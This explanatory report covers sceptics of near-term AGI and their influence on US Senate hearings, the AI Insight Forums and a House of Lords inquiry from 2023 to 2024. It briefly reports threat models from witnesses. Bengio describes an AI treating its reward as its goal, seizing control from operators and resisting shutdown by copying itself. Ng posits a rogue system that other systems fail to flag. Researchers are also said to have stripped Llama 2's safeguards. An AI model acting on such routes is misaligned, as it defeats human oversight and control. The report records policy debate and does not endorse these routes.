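# Sceptics of near-term AGI and their influence on governments, 2023–2026

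## Who the sceptics are, what they claim, and how influence is judged

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all intellectual work. Since 2023 the heads of leading AI companies have said that it may be only a few years away, and governments have had to decide whether to believe them. The sceptics are researchers, investors, open-source advocates and scholars who have told legislators and ministers that AGI is distant, or that the idea is too confused or too hyped to guide policy. The label refers only to their view of AGI, since some of them want strict rules for AI and others want very few.

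### What AGI means, and why its date matters

Definitions of AGI differ enough to change estimates of when it will arrive. The term dates from 1997, according to the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, and was meant to contrast with expert systems, rule-based programs that each worked in one narrow field. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, used it for technology that can automate complex knowledge work at or above human level. *Are We All Wrong About AI?*, an account of a February 2025 research conference from the French business school HEC Paris, defined it as AI that surpasses human intellect in every domain. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a commercial definition, AI that can make $100 billion in profits. A system that did most office work competently would meet Kannegieter's definition but not HEC's,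 so two witnesses who give a committee different dates may be using different definitions.

Superintelligence goes beyond AGI: it is AI that is far better than the best people at nearly everything. A timeline is an estimate of when AGI, or some other capability, will arrive. Some sceptics dislike being asked when AGI will arrive because they reject the term. At the Paris conference, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed it, arguing that human intelligence is itself quite specialised. Michael Jordan, a computer scientist and statistician at Berkeley, would have preferred people to keep saying "machine learning".

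A government's belief about timing still affects what it does. Kannegieter was responding to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose manuscript *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicted AGI as soon as 2027 and a race between the United States and China to reach superintelligence. Kannegieter argued that officials who believe in a three-year race can justify nearly anything to win it, from nationalising laboratories to keeping out foreign researchers or banning certain large models. If they expect to have ten years, he argued, they can fund safety research and build some trust with rival states. Several of the test scores behind his doubts about 2027 are now badly out of date, but this part of his argument does not depend on them.

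However, views about when AGI will arrive are only weakly linked to policy. Kannegieter wrote that a delay is no reason to stop caring. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reports that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI futures at Cambridge, told the AFP news agency that even if AGI comes much later than the companies predict, it deserves the kind of planning that people would give to another pandemic. Belief in early AGI does not reliably lead to tight control either. The AI Now Institute argues that it has had the opposite effect in Washington, where the Biden and Trump administrations both backed American firms in the race and the promise of AGI gave officials an excuse not to address present harms.

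### Five claims that travel together

Officials usually hear several claims from sceptics at once. One is that AGI is far off, and another is that large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots and agents, cannot reach it. Others are that AI spreads slowly through the economy, that fears of human extinction are overblown, and that talk of AGI serves the firms that sell AI. None of these claims implies any other, and hardly anyone in the debate holds all five.

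Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, told a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on 16 May 2023 that AGI is far off. *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the record of the hearing, quotes him as saying "We're not that close to artificial general intelligence" and, a few sentences later, "maybe let's say it's 50 years". He gave the number in passing in an answer about jobs, just after saying that nobody knew whether the effect on employment would take 10 years or 100, so it is better read as a sign of his attitude than as a forecast. Marcus had also told the senators that AI was already changing things faster than almost any technology in history, which is nearly the opposite of the claim that AI spreads slowly.

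LeCun's best-known claim, made in Paris, is that "we are never going to reach human intelligence by training AI on text alone", "despite what people with financial interests claim". He argues that such systems lack a world model, an internal model of how the physical world responds to actions, which babies build by watching and touching things. He thinks another method might work, and Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he left Meta to build world models at a start-up called AMI. Someone who thinks LLMs will not lead to human-level AI can therefore still spend years trying to reach it by another method.

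A much-cited survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a learned society, is easy to misread for the same reason. Of nearly 500 researchers, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Barfield took this as support for LeCun, and as of early 2025 it did support him. But the respondents were judging whether scaling would suffice, so someone who expected a new method to produce AGI within five years could have given the same answer.

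Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the main proponents of the claim that AI will spread slowly. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that firms and institutions take decades to absorb a general-purpose technology, whatever the models can do in a laboratory. They could accept an announcement of AGI next month without changing their forecast, and in May 2025 they published a piece called "AGI Is Not a Milestone". The AI Now Institute cites that piece beside a sentence on whether AGI is two years away, which shows how easily a claim about economic effects can be mistaken for one about when AGI will arrive.

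Andrew Ng, who helped to start the Google Brain research group and co-founded the teaching company Coursera, supplies the case against extinction fears. Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, told senators in December 2023 that he saw no plausible path from AI to human extinction, and he sketched how one might put a number on the risk. He listed the steps of a catastrophe over the next hundred years, guessed a ceiling for the chance of each, and multiplied:

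- one of the world's top systems goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity (less than 1 in 1,000);
- other leading systems fail to spot it and raise the alarm (less than 1 in 100);
- it gains the means to kill everyone (less than 1 in 100).

The product is 1 in 10 million. Ng called the exercise hypothetical and his assumptions debatable, and the multiplication is the part most open to criticism. Each later figure has to be the probability given that the earlier step has happened, and a system that can go wrong without its makers noticing is probably also better than average at escaping other monitors and acquiring dangerous means. He also supported the first figure with the good behaviour of 2023 systems, which is weak evidence about a whole century. Ng gave no date for AGI and his argument did not need one, which matters for sorting the sceptics' claims. Elsewhere in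 the statement he was closer to an enthusiast, looking forward to cheap machine intelligence that would let anyone hire "an army of smart, well-informed staff".

The sceptics' most widely shared charge is that talk of AGI serves the companies selling AI. The AI Now Institute holds that the promise of AGI keeps investment flowing into data and computing power, where a handful of firms already dominate. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt told AFP that companies have made large investments which "have to pay off", and that their warnings of danger make everyone else dependent on them. Speaking in New Delhi in October 2026, Ng listed publicity, investors' money and regulatory capture (rules shaped to suit the firms they are supposed to govern) as benefits to the companies, according to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026). A sceptic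 can make this charge without dismissing the fears themselves. Kersting said he "can understand" worries about losing control of AI, though he expects machines to take a very long time to match human intelligence, if they ever do.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives the fullest reply. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. He adds that the company heads who now warn about AI gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere and that people with nothing to sell share it. It is weaker evidence against the narrower complaint that firms tell investors AGI is close because their funding depends on it. Knowing the firms' motives would also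 not help an official judge when AGI will arrive.

### The actors and their interests

The sceptics can also be accused of arguing from self-interest. HEC Paris observed that LeCun argued against text-trained models while at Meta, which was betting on AI smart glasses. His *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023) defended open release before the Senate Intelligence Committee while Meta was giving away its Llama models. His current start-up gains if investors lose faith in LLMs. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), published on 1 October 2026, reported both his view of the danger and his plans for the company. Ng's business interests include AI Fund, the venture firm that posted his statement (2023) on its site.

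Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, had two partners at the closed forums that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held in late 2023. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, as a participant in October. Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023) named Martin Casado among those due at the December session on "doomsday scenarios". Andreessen based his argument on the benefits of AI. In an essay published a week before his forum, he called any pause that leads to preventable deaths "a form of murder", according to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023).

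The open-source groups are borderline cases. They include Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for anyone to download, and EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory whose director, Stella Biderman, attended the same forum as Andreessen. VentureBeat's *Hugging Face CEO tells US House open source AI is extremely aligned* reports that the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the House Science Committee that open science and open-source AI fit American values and interests. That argument does not depend on a view about AGI, but officials are more likely to accept it if they think very dangerous models are a long way off, because the main reason for restricting downloads is then weaker.

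| Who, and when they spoke | Post or stake at the time | Claim about AGI | What they asked of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, September 2023 | Chief AI scientist at Meta, which released open models; professor at New York University | Even the most powerful systems are "quite far" from human intelligence; no date | Common standards among democracies, transparency and testing requirements, room for open release |
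| Gary Marcus, May 2023 | Emeritus professor at New York University; founder of AI companies | "Not that close"; perhaps 50 years | A Cabinet-level AI body, an international agency, independent safety review before release |
| Andrew Ng, December 2023 | Founder of DeepLearning.AI, co-founder of Coursera, head of AI Fund | No date; sees no plausible path to extinction | Rules for applications instead of models, transparency from platforms with large reach, money for agencies to measure risk |
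| Andreessen Horowitz, October and December 2023 | Investor in AI start-ups | Argued from AI's benefits, not from a date | No pause in development |
| Hugging Face and EleutherAI, 2023 | A company that hosts open models; a non-profit that builds them | None needed for their case | Support for open science and open-source AI |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2025 | Princeton researchers; authors of a book and newsletter called *AI Snake Oil* | AGI is no milestone for policy; effects arrive slowly | Resilience to harm, in preference to limits on who may build models |

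Marcus and Ng favoured different kinds of regulation. Marcus wanted independent scientists to examine systems before wide release, in something like a clinical trial, and a new federal body because he thought existing agencies could not keep up. Ng wanted to regulate medical devices, lending software and self-driving cars according to what they do. He opposed licensing and compute thresholds, which trigger legal requirements based on the amount of computation used to train a model. He wrote that such thresholds make no more sense than regulating motors by horsepower, since a small motor can also go into a dangerous medical device. He thought burdensome rules on model-building would "pull up the ladder" behind the biggest firms.

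Marcus's nearest ally on policy at his hearing was Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which is trying to build AGI. Altman asked Congress to consider licences for the most capable models and supported Marcus's call for a global body. Scepticism about timing therefore does not determine which policies a person wants. An official who accepts that AGI is 50 years away still has to choose between Marcus's programme and Ng's.

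### Uptake and attribution

A sceptic can testify without having any effect, and a government can have its own reasons for doing what a sceptic asked. This report uses two tests to distinguish these possibilities.

Uptake is graded on four levels, using only the resulting document or decision. At the first level, the sceptic's claim is absent. At the second, the official body reports it as one view that it heard. At the third, the body states the claim as its own view. At the fourth, the body gives the claim as a reason for a decision. Each claim is graded separately because officials often adopt one and leave the rest. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) ended the December forum by naming points on which he thought all could agree, among them that open-source competition could help to make AI safer if leading developers met a condition about how they build. That claim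 about openness reaches the third level because he stated it as his own view, but he did not address when AGI will come in that sentence.

Attribution is the evidence that the sceptic's intervention, and not something else, produced the uptake. Four things bear on it.

Citations are the first evidence considered here because they are easy to check. A footnote to a witness shows that the drafters had the witness's words, though drafters also cite people who agree with a conclusion they have already reached. Sceptics also cite one another, so an idea that reaches a committee through one sceptic may have come from another. Ng's statement to the Senate, for example, cites Narayanan and Kapoor for the point that current models are good at avoiding accidental harm.

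Changes between drafts are stronger evidence of influence, when the drafts survive. If drafters remove a clause after a witness criticises it, the timing is at least consistent with influence, and any new wording may match the witness's closely enough to show its source.

Officials' own accounts can reveal what no document records, but officials have reasons to present a process as calm and well advised. After the December forum, Schumer told reporters that the panellists had brought a calmer approach than the public warnings about AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*. The panel included Ng, but also Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. Schumer's remark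 describes the mood of the forum but doesn't show who, if anyone, changed his mind. Reports of access have the same limit. Axios wrote that Andreessen had Schumer's ear, which shows only that he could make his case.

A government may also go easy on AI companies for reasons unrelated to AGI scepticism, such as wanting a national champion, heavy spending on lobbying by those companies, or fear of falling behind China. Sceptics often use these arguments themselves, which makes the influence of their scepticism harder to isolate. LeCun told the Intelligence Committee that openness would let America improve its models faster than potential adversaries could build on them. A senator persuaded by that argument could follow LeCun's advice on open models without having any opinion about how far off AGI is.

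An invented example shows how the two tests work. A parliamentary committee drafts a report that recommends licences for all AI models above a compute threshold. In March a professor tells the committee that AGI is at least 30 years away and that large firms are stoking fear to keep out competitors. The final report, published in June, drops the licences. It describes AGI as "too remote to justify licensing at present", with a footnote citing the professor, and later mentions that "one witness" accused the large firms of self-interest.

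The claim about timing reaches the top level of uptake, since the committee gives it as the reason for its decision. The claim about self-interest reaches only the second. Attribution is strong for the wording, because there is a citation and the text changed after the professor spoke. It is weak for the decision, because the committee would very likely have dropped the licences without the professor. In April the industry minister had written to the committee's chair, asking her to drop them because they would apply to a domestic start-up that the government was subsidising. A clerk later recalls that the letter settled the matter and that the staff then went through the evidence for a respectable reason. The letter and the clerk's account don't change the uptake grade, but without them an outside reader would have credited the professor with both the decision and the wording.

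## The US Senate's hearings, forums and roadmap, 2023–2024

In 2023 senators heard the sceptics at public committee hearings and at AI Insight Forums. At the hearings, each senator had a few minutes to question the witnesses. Schumer and three colleagues ran the nine forums, which Axios reported were held behind closed doors. Bourgon recalled that the organisers asked for written statements of up to five pages. Those statements are the best public evidence of what the guests argued, though any guest may have persuaded a senator with a remark that was never written down.

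### Marcus and the Judiciary subcommittee

Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut opened the hearing of 16 May 2023 with a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. His three witnesses were Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Marcus. Marcus was the only one who did not speak for a company and the only one who thought AGI was far away.

Marcus gave reasons for his loose estimate of 50 years. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he told Blumenthal that current systems were unreliable, could not really plan and had limited powers of reasoning. He later added that nobody had yet invented some of the basic methods. But when Blumenthal asked how soon AI might learn by itself and become self-aware, Marcus said he had no idea about self-awareness and that much greater self-improvement could come in 2 years or in 20. The possibility of 2 years is hard to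 reconcile with a firm estimate of 50. An AI that was substantially improving itself by 2025 would probably match people before 2073 unless the improvement soon stopped, and Marcus did not argue that it would.

Blumenthal did not take up Marcus's estimate of 50 years. Marcus had ended his answer by pointing out that Altman had never named his worst fear, and Blumenthal turned straight to Altman. No senator in the first round of questions asked Marcus to defend his estimate. Towards the end of the hearing, Blumenthal expressed nearly the opposite view. After mentioning that he had talked to Altman in private, he said that the danger from more capable systems "certainly may be closer than a lot of people appreciate".

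Altman, who was trying to build AGI, was not much more definite than Marcus about when it would arrive. When Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii doubted that anyone could design a licensing scheme for so vast a technology, he replied that the licences were for the approach to AGI, which "may take a long time", and not for what models could do in 2023. Marcus thought AGI was 50 years away but wanted controls sooner than Altman did. He asked for outside experts to review products that already existed, such as Auto-GPT, open-source software that gave a language model access to the internet and to source code. He wanted somebody to check it for security problems before release.

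Several senators liked the idea of a new agency. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina wanted one that could issue and revoke licences. Peter Welch of Vermont said that Congress "absolutely" had to have an agency. Others were less enthusiastic. John Kennedy of Louisiana called Marcus's proposed safety review "a good one" but was not sure he agreed with it. Josh Hawley of Missouri said that industries usually capture the agencies meant to oversee them, and suggested letting injured people sue the AI companies instead. Blumenthal warned that the companies' scientists would easily outmanoeuvre any regulator that lacked money and expertise.

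The senators who backed an agency adopted the proposal as their own view, which is the third level of uptake. Marcus deserves little of the credit, because Altman had also asked for an agency, and Welch had introduced a bill for a digital commission the year before, when he was still in the House.

Montgomery argued for a different approach, which IBM called precision regulation, with rules for particular uses of AI and none for the technology itself. Hirono objected in May that a law that sorts AI by use would be hard to apply to a system with thousands of uses, since the same tool can write a joke or help somebody commit election fraud. Neither argument required an opinion about AGI. In December, Ng pressed senators to adopt much the same approach as Montgomery's.

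### LeCun and the Intelligence Committee

LeCun testified on 19 September 2023 at a hearing on AI and national security. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia chaired the hearing, and the other witnesses included the political scientist Jeffrey Ding and the military affairs specialist Benjamin Jensen (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

In his written testimony, LeCun acknowledged that the success of LLMs had surprised people in the field, including him. He then argued that fluent language makes these systems look more intelligent than they are. He wrote that they had limited abilities to reason, and that a child can quickly learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, while no domestic robot could do it.

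The dishwasher is a good example of what AI lacked, but it bears on only some definitions of AGI. A system with no physical skills could write software, do accounts and run experiments by instructing human technicians. Under a definition confined to knowledge work, like the one Bengio gave senators in December, the lack of a capable robot would not delay AGI. LeCun's point about reasoning, which he made in half a sentence, was more relevant to a committee worried about national security.

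He spent much more of the testimony on open release. Besides the argument about staying ahead of rival countries, he wrote that outsiders who can examine a model will find its weaknesses, and that a shared base model would give an industry something to build on, as the internet did. He wrote of open-sourcing "current" tools and did not claim that companies should release every model. He also praised the voluntary safety commitments that the White House had obtained from Meta and other AI companies, and welcomed work with regulators on standards for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

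In his testimony, LeCun wrote that models were far from human intelligence and, in a separate passage a few paragraphs away, that they were safe to release. He did not say that the first claim supported the second, but left readers to connect them. A senator could accept that models were far from human intelligence and still doubt that they were safe to release, since a model far below human level may still help a criminal.

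### Andreessen and the forum on innovation

On 24 October, Marc Andreessen attended the second Insight Forum, which covered how to support American innovation in AI. The U.S. Senate's list of participants also includes other investors, such as John Doerr and Steve Case, and the heads of a civil-rights organisation and a trade-union technology institute. *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (Tegmark, 2023) set out five policy recommendations from the Future of Life Institute, which had organised that spring's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models.

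Andreessen's argument about AI's benefits suited that agenda, since anyone who asks how to support innovation already assumes that more of it is desirable. The question can be answered without forecasting AGI, so there is no claim about timing to assess here. Senators who came away opposed to a pause could have held any view about how far off AGI was.

### The forum on doomsday scenarios

Both sides attended a Senate forum on 6 December. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists fifteen outside participants. Seven came from companies or investment firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and four from universities. Ng and Casado argued directly against the fear of catastrophe. Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, thought people were framing the issue badly.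 The participants most worried about losing control of AI were Bourgon and two of the field's best-known academics, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal. Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award in computing with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton.

In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) gave the first hour to risks and the second to remedies. He asked how many more breakthroughs stood between LLMs and superintelligence, and whether other countries would hold back if the United States did. He also asked his guests to stop comparing AI with electricity or nuclear power, because he considered it more dangerous than electricity and, in most of its applications, less dangerous than nuclear power. Ng's written statement compares AI with electricity in its first paragraph and relies on the comparison throughout, so Schumer had rejected Ng's starting point before the discussion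 began.

### When AGI might come

Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, defined AGI as autonomous systems that match or surpass people in most or all knowledge work. He told senators that he, Hinton and LeCun all expected it in a few years to a few decades. This is Bengio's account of the view of LeCun, who disagreed with him about the danger, and he did not say where in the range LeCun stood. The account is compatible with LeCun's own testimony, because somebody who expects AGI in 15 years can truthfully call present systems "quite far" from human intelligence. Fifteen years is also not long to set up a regulator and negotiate with other countries. If Bengio described LeCun's view correctly, they differed mainly about whether people could keep such systems under control.

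Russell was more cautious about forecasts. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, reported that some experts thought AGI imminent but warned that such claims are hard to evaluate, because nobody understood how LLMs worked inside and an answer that looked original might be a blend of things the model had read. He thought LLMs were probably one part of what AGI would require, and that researchers did not know the other parts. LeCun's opinion of LLMs was similar, but Russell concluded that he would rather prepare early, even if there turned out to be time to spare. He noted that many groups were already trying to build agents with LLMs as components, and that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year had come to think AGI much closer than people had previously estimated.

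Bourgon (2023), in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, also conceded that it was hard to predict when general human-level AI would arrive. He reported that a growing number of researchers expected it within a decade and potentially within a few years. Kaplan (2023), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* that AI's impact would likely be comparable to that of the industrial revolution and might begin in the coming decade.

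In their written statements, the sceptics Ng, Casado and Omaar neither countered these ranges with dates of their own nor argued that AGI was far off, although Casado complained that alarmists might be overestimating AI's capabilities. A senator who read all the papers would have found only one side's estimates of whether AGI might arrive in the next ten years.

Bengio added that some of the danger did not depend on AGI. An AI able to invent a deadly, easily spread virus would be a grave threat even if it did everything else badly. This made AGI's arrival date less important for senators than it looked, because a long timeline would not rule out such a disaster.

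### Compute thresholds

President Biden had signed an executive order on 30 October that required developers of models above a compute threshold to report to the government. Ng had this order in mind when he compared such thresholds to regulating motors by horsepower. He distinguished between a technology and its applications. He called a model that sits in a company's data centre, not yet available to users, "essentially a piece of math". It becomes an application when engineers build it into a product, such as a tool for medical diagnosis, and he thought regulation should begin there. He also wanted stricter duties for products with more users, so that a chatbot with 100 million users would face demands that a research project with 100 would not.

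Bengio defended thresholds on the grounds that developers often learn what a large model can do only after training it, so a regulator who wants to act earlier needs an indicator that is available before training. The horsepower comparison does not account for this, because an engineer knows roughly what a motor will do before switching it on. Bengio argued that computation was a reasonable indicator, since the most capable systems had all needed a great deal of it and regulators could leave smaller ones under lighter control. He accepted that the threshold would have to move as training became more efficient.

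Bourgon cared about compute for another reason, enforcement. Advanced chips are expensive and hard to obtain, so a government can keep a register of where they are and who owns them. He wanted the United States to explore an alliance that would confine the hardware for frontier AI to a limited number of monitored clusters. The alliance would also forbid anyone, including governments and militaries, from building smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. His proposal went far beyond the executive order's reporting rule, and Ng's arguments about thresholds barely apply to it.

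Ng's comparison holds for the harms he listed. A small model can give bad medical advice or produce disinformation, and a threshold will miss it. But he also admitted that people can build more dangerous things with large motors than with small ones, which concedes a good part of Bengio's case. They disagreed about whether a model can do serious damage before anybody has turned it into a product. If developers can lose control of a system while they are still training or testing it, rules for applications come too late, which is why Bengio wanted evidence of safety before full training as well as before release. If they can't, Ng's approach covers most of what matters and spares small companies a burden. Ng offered little on this point except his estimate of 1 in 10 million for an AI takeover, so his case against thresholds depended on that estimate.

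Even some supporters of licensing had doubts about compute as a measure. In May Altman had told Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia that a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide who needed a licence. He would have preferred a threshold based on capability, such as whether a model could help create new biological agents.

### Who has to prove what

Ng complained that most arguments that AI could cause human extinction amount to "it could happen". He wrote that he could not prove that AI would not kill everyone, just as he could not prove that radio waves from Earth would not bring hostile aliens. He wanted people who feared a catastrophe to list the steps that would lead to it so that somebody could estimate how likely each one was.

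Bengio's statement partly meets that demand. He described three ways in which an AI system could end up with dangerous goals. Somebody could deliberately tell it to preserve itself above all else. Developers could fail to instil the goals they intended, since no one knew how to do so reliably. Or a system trained with rewards could come to treat the reward as its goal and take control from its operators to secure it. He then listed ways the system might resist shutdown, such as copying itself across the internet. He gave no probabilities, and acknowledged a limit to how confident anyone can be about dangers that nobody has reproduced in a laboratory. But his account is more specific than "it could happen", and Ng's three-step calculation did not cover the routes individually.

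Ng was more specific about biological weapons. He pointed out that ChatGPT can tell you how to win an Olympic medal without making it any easier to win one, and said most of the biologists he had consulted thought a bioweapon would remain hard to make. He also argued that there would be an early warning, since well-funded drug companies should be able to use AI to produce many new cures cheaply before terrorists can use it to make dangerous organisms. His point about the difficulty of making a weapon was serious, but the early warning was a weaker argument because a cure, unlike a poison, has to work in patients without harming them. Russell cited research in which a drug-discovery system had needed only a trivial change to propose thousands of highly toxic compounds.

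Bengio and Russell thought developers should have to prove that their systems were safe. Bengio compared powerful AI to a new drug, which a company must show is safe before it can be sold. Russell accepted that "safe" was too vague to enforce and suggested starting with a few prohibited behaviours, such as a system copying itself to other computers or divulging classified information. Any system that did one of these things would have to come off the market.

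Both camps supported federal funding for research into AI's risks. Ng asked Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Energy and other agencies to work out how likely each catastrophe was, and expected the work to show which fears were groundless. Bourgon suggested more money for NIST to research how to test models for dangerous capabilities, as preparation for regulation.

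Janet Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society, told senators that the best way to address theoretical future risks was to deal with the ways AI was already harming Americans (*Written statement US Senate AI Insight Forum*, 2023). Her position fits neither camp. Ng also worried that talk of catastrophe distracted Congress from risky products, but Haven went well beyond his proposals by calling for an enforceable framework with civil-rights protections, data-protection requirements and the option not to use AI.

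### Casado and Omaar

Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, called "AI doomerism" a danger in itself because it could lead to rules that would stifle useful work. Most of his statement defends open-source AI. He argued that software is safer when many people can inspect it, that licensing would help the largest companies shut out start-ups, and that academics could not afford to build large models of their own. He also wrote that if regulation slowed American firms, China would gain both militarily and in its influence over the world's technology.

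Advocates of AI safety often object that models are black boxes whose reasoning nobody can explain. Casado told senators that recent advances had "solved this problem", which was plainly wrong, and he cited no research. Russell wrote for the same forum that the internals of these systems were largely impossible to understand, and Bourgon wrote that nobody had any real understanding of how they worked. The error also weakened Casado's main argument, because programmers can find faults in open-source code by reading it line by line, but an open-weight model consists of billions of numbers that nobody in 2023 could inspect for hidden faults in the same way.

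Bengio illustrated the risk of open release with Llama 2, Meta's open model, whose safety protections researchers had removed with little effort and a few hundred dollars. He wanted a regulator, rather than the head of a company, to decide whether a powerful frontier model could be made open, but he did not ask for a ban. Russell proposed a stricter rule, under which every copy of an open system would have to register itself and carry code that let a regulator switch it off. He had just explained how easily people strip the safeguards out of open models. They could presumably remove the switch too, so a regulator who took his requirement seriously would probably have to forbid open release. Casado therefore had some reason to fear that regulation would prohibit open-source AI.

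Omaar made the most careful case of the three. In *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, Omaar (2023) objected to the phrase "God-like AI", which the investor Ian Hogarth had popularised that April, because religious language polarises a question that needs evidence. Schumer used similar language in opening the forum, when he spoke of AI so powerful that people would see it as a "digital god". Omaar compared the fear of AGI with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The comparison is weak in one respect, because physicists could judge the black-hole scare using well-tested theories, whereas Omaar herself described research on AI safety as still nascent. For that reason, she doubted that an international panel modelled on the UN's climate body would find any solid consensus.

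Because policymakers could not know which experts were right, she proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would agree on a definition of AGI, devise tests for it, and settle in advance whom to notify if somebody built it. She stressed that the plan did not assume AGI was imminent. It was the only one of the sceptics' proposals to the Senate that would have made the argument about timing easier to settle. But companies would take part voluntarily, and if Bourgon was right about the danger, a warning issued only once AGI existed would leave little time to act.

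### Schumer's conclusions and the roadmap

Schumer ended the forum with four points he thought everyone could accept. He had begun by leaving open what guardrails, "if any", Congress should adopt, but in closing he said it must create and enforce them, for both long-term risks and short-term ones such as bias. He also called research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, "key to decreasing existential risk", and wanted the federal government to make sure it happened quickly.

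Ng is unlikely to have agreed with this last point. On the question that divided the forum, Schumer had adopted a central claim of Bengio and Bourgon as his own view, and he did not mention the claim that the fears were vastly overhyped. He also said nothing in closing about how far off AGI was, compute thresholds or licences. The sceptics did better on open source, where he accepted that competition could help with safety, but only if leading developers took "a more modular and open approach". The word "modular" does not appear in the statements of Ng, Casado, Omaar, Bengio, Russell or Bourgon, so the condition may have come from another guest, from the discussion or from Schumer's staff.

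The shift from "if any" to "must" is only weak evidence that Bengio's side won the argument that morning. Schumer had called the forum to discuss how to prevent doomsday scenarios, and his staff may have drafted both statements beforehand.

Schumer and his three colleagues published their conclusions in May 2024 as the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*. They said their work began with three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023, the last of them classified, and continued with the nine forums. Any one sceptic's influence on the roadmap is hard to identify, because the group heard many speakers over several months and the senators also received classified information that outsiders cannot compare with the result. The two camps also agreed on some proposals. Both Ng and Bourgon had asked for more money for NIST, for instance, so a senator who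 supported it could have been following either man, or neither.

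## The House of Lords inquiry into large language models, 2023–2024

While senators were holding their forums, a committee of the House of Lords, Britain's unelected upper chamber, was asking many of the same questions. The British government had just rebuilt its AI policy around the risks of the most advanced models. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a taskforce to speed up the country's own AI development. By September it had renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce and stressed its role in evaluating risk. On 1 and 2 November it hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where it confirmed that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute, with about £400 million to spend by the end of the decade.

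The Lords inquiry opened on 7 July 2023, according to UK Parliament's *Large language models*. The same day, ministers announced that they had disbanded the AI Council, an advisory body that had promoted the growth and adoption of AI. Baroness Stowell of Beeston, a Conservative, chaired the inquiry. Her committee heard 41 expert witnesses and received more than 900 pages of written evidence.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* in February 2024. Unlike the Senate's roadmap, the report has footnotes that let a reader check which witness supported most of its claims. The footnotes would not necessarily reveal any influence from Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist who gave the committee technical advice throughout the inquiry, because an adviser can shape a conclusion without being cited.

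Before hearing any evidence, the peers had decided to concentrate on the next three years. This removed much of the dispute about AGI, because witnesses who expected it in 10 years could agree with those who expected it in 50 that it would not arrive by early 2027.

### What the witnesses argued

Ian Hogarth, the investor who had popularised the phrase "God-like AI", now chaired the government's taskforce. At the first hearing, on 12 September, a peer asked him whether the technology was overhyped. Hogarth said he would pick "underhyped" (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He argued that the computation available to a model had grown by a factor of 100 million in a decade and might grow by up to another factor of a million in the next. He expected some slowing, because annual budgets could not keep rising at the old rate for ever, but he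 thought people underestimate exponential growth because they do not naturally think in exponentials.

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge and a former member of the disbanded AI Council, sat beside him. Lawrence told the peers that no form of universal intelligence could ever dominate, which resembles LeCun's objection that human intelligence is itself specialised. He disliked the term "artificial intelligence" and preferred to call an LLM a "human analogue machine", because he thought it reconstructs human thought from human writing. But he did not favour leaving things alone. He compared the moment to the invention of writing and worried that software engineers, like ancient scribes, would hold too much power over everyone else.

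The fullest disagreement about loss of control came a week later. Russell called LLMs "a piece of the puzzle", a view he repeated to the Senate in December. Current systems could not yet make and carry out long-term plans, an ability he thought a system would need to overcome human resistance. He could not say with any certainty that researchers would take more than 20 years to develop it. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of the LLM company Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from large language models. Their views are compatible, since Blunsom was talking about LLMs and Russell was worried about what developers might build with them.

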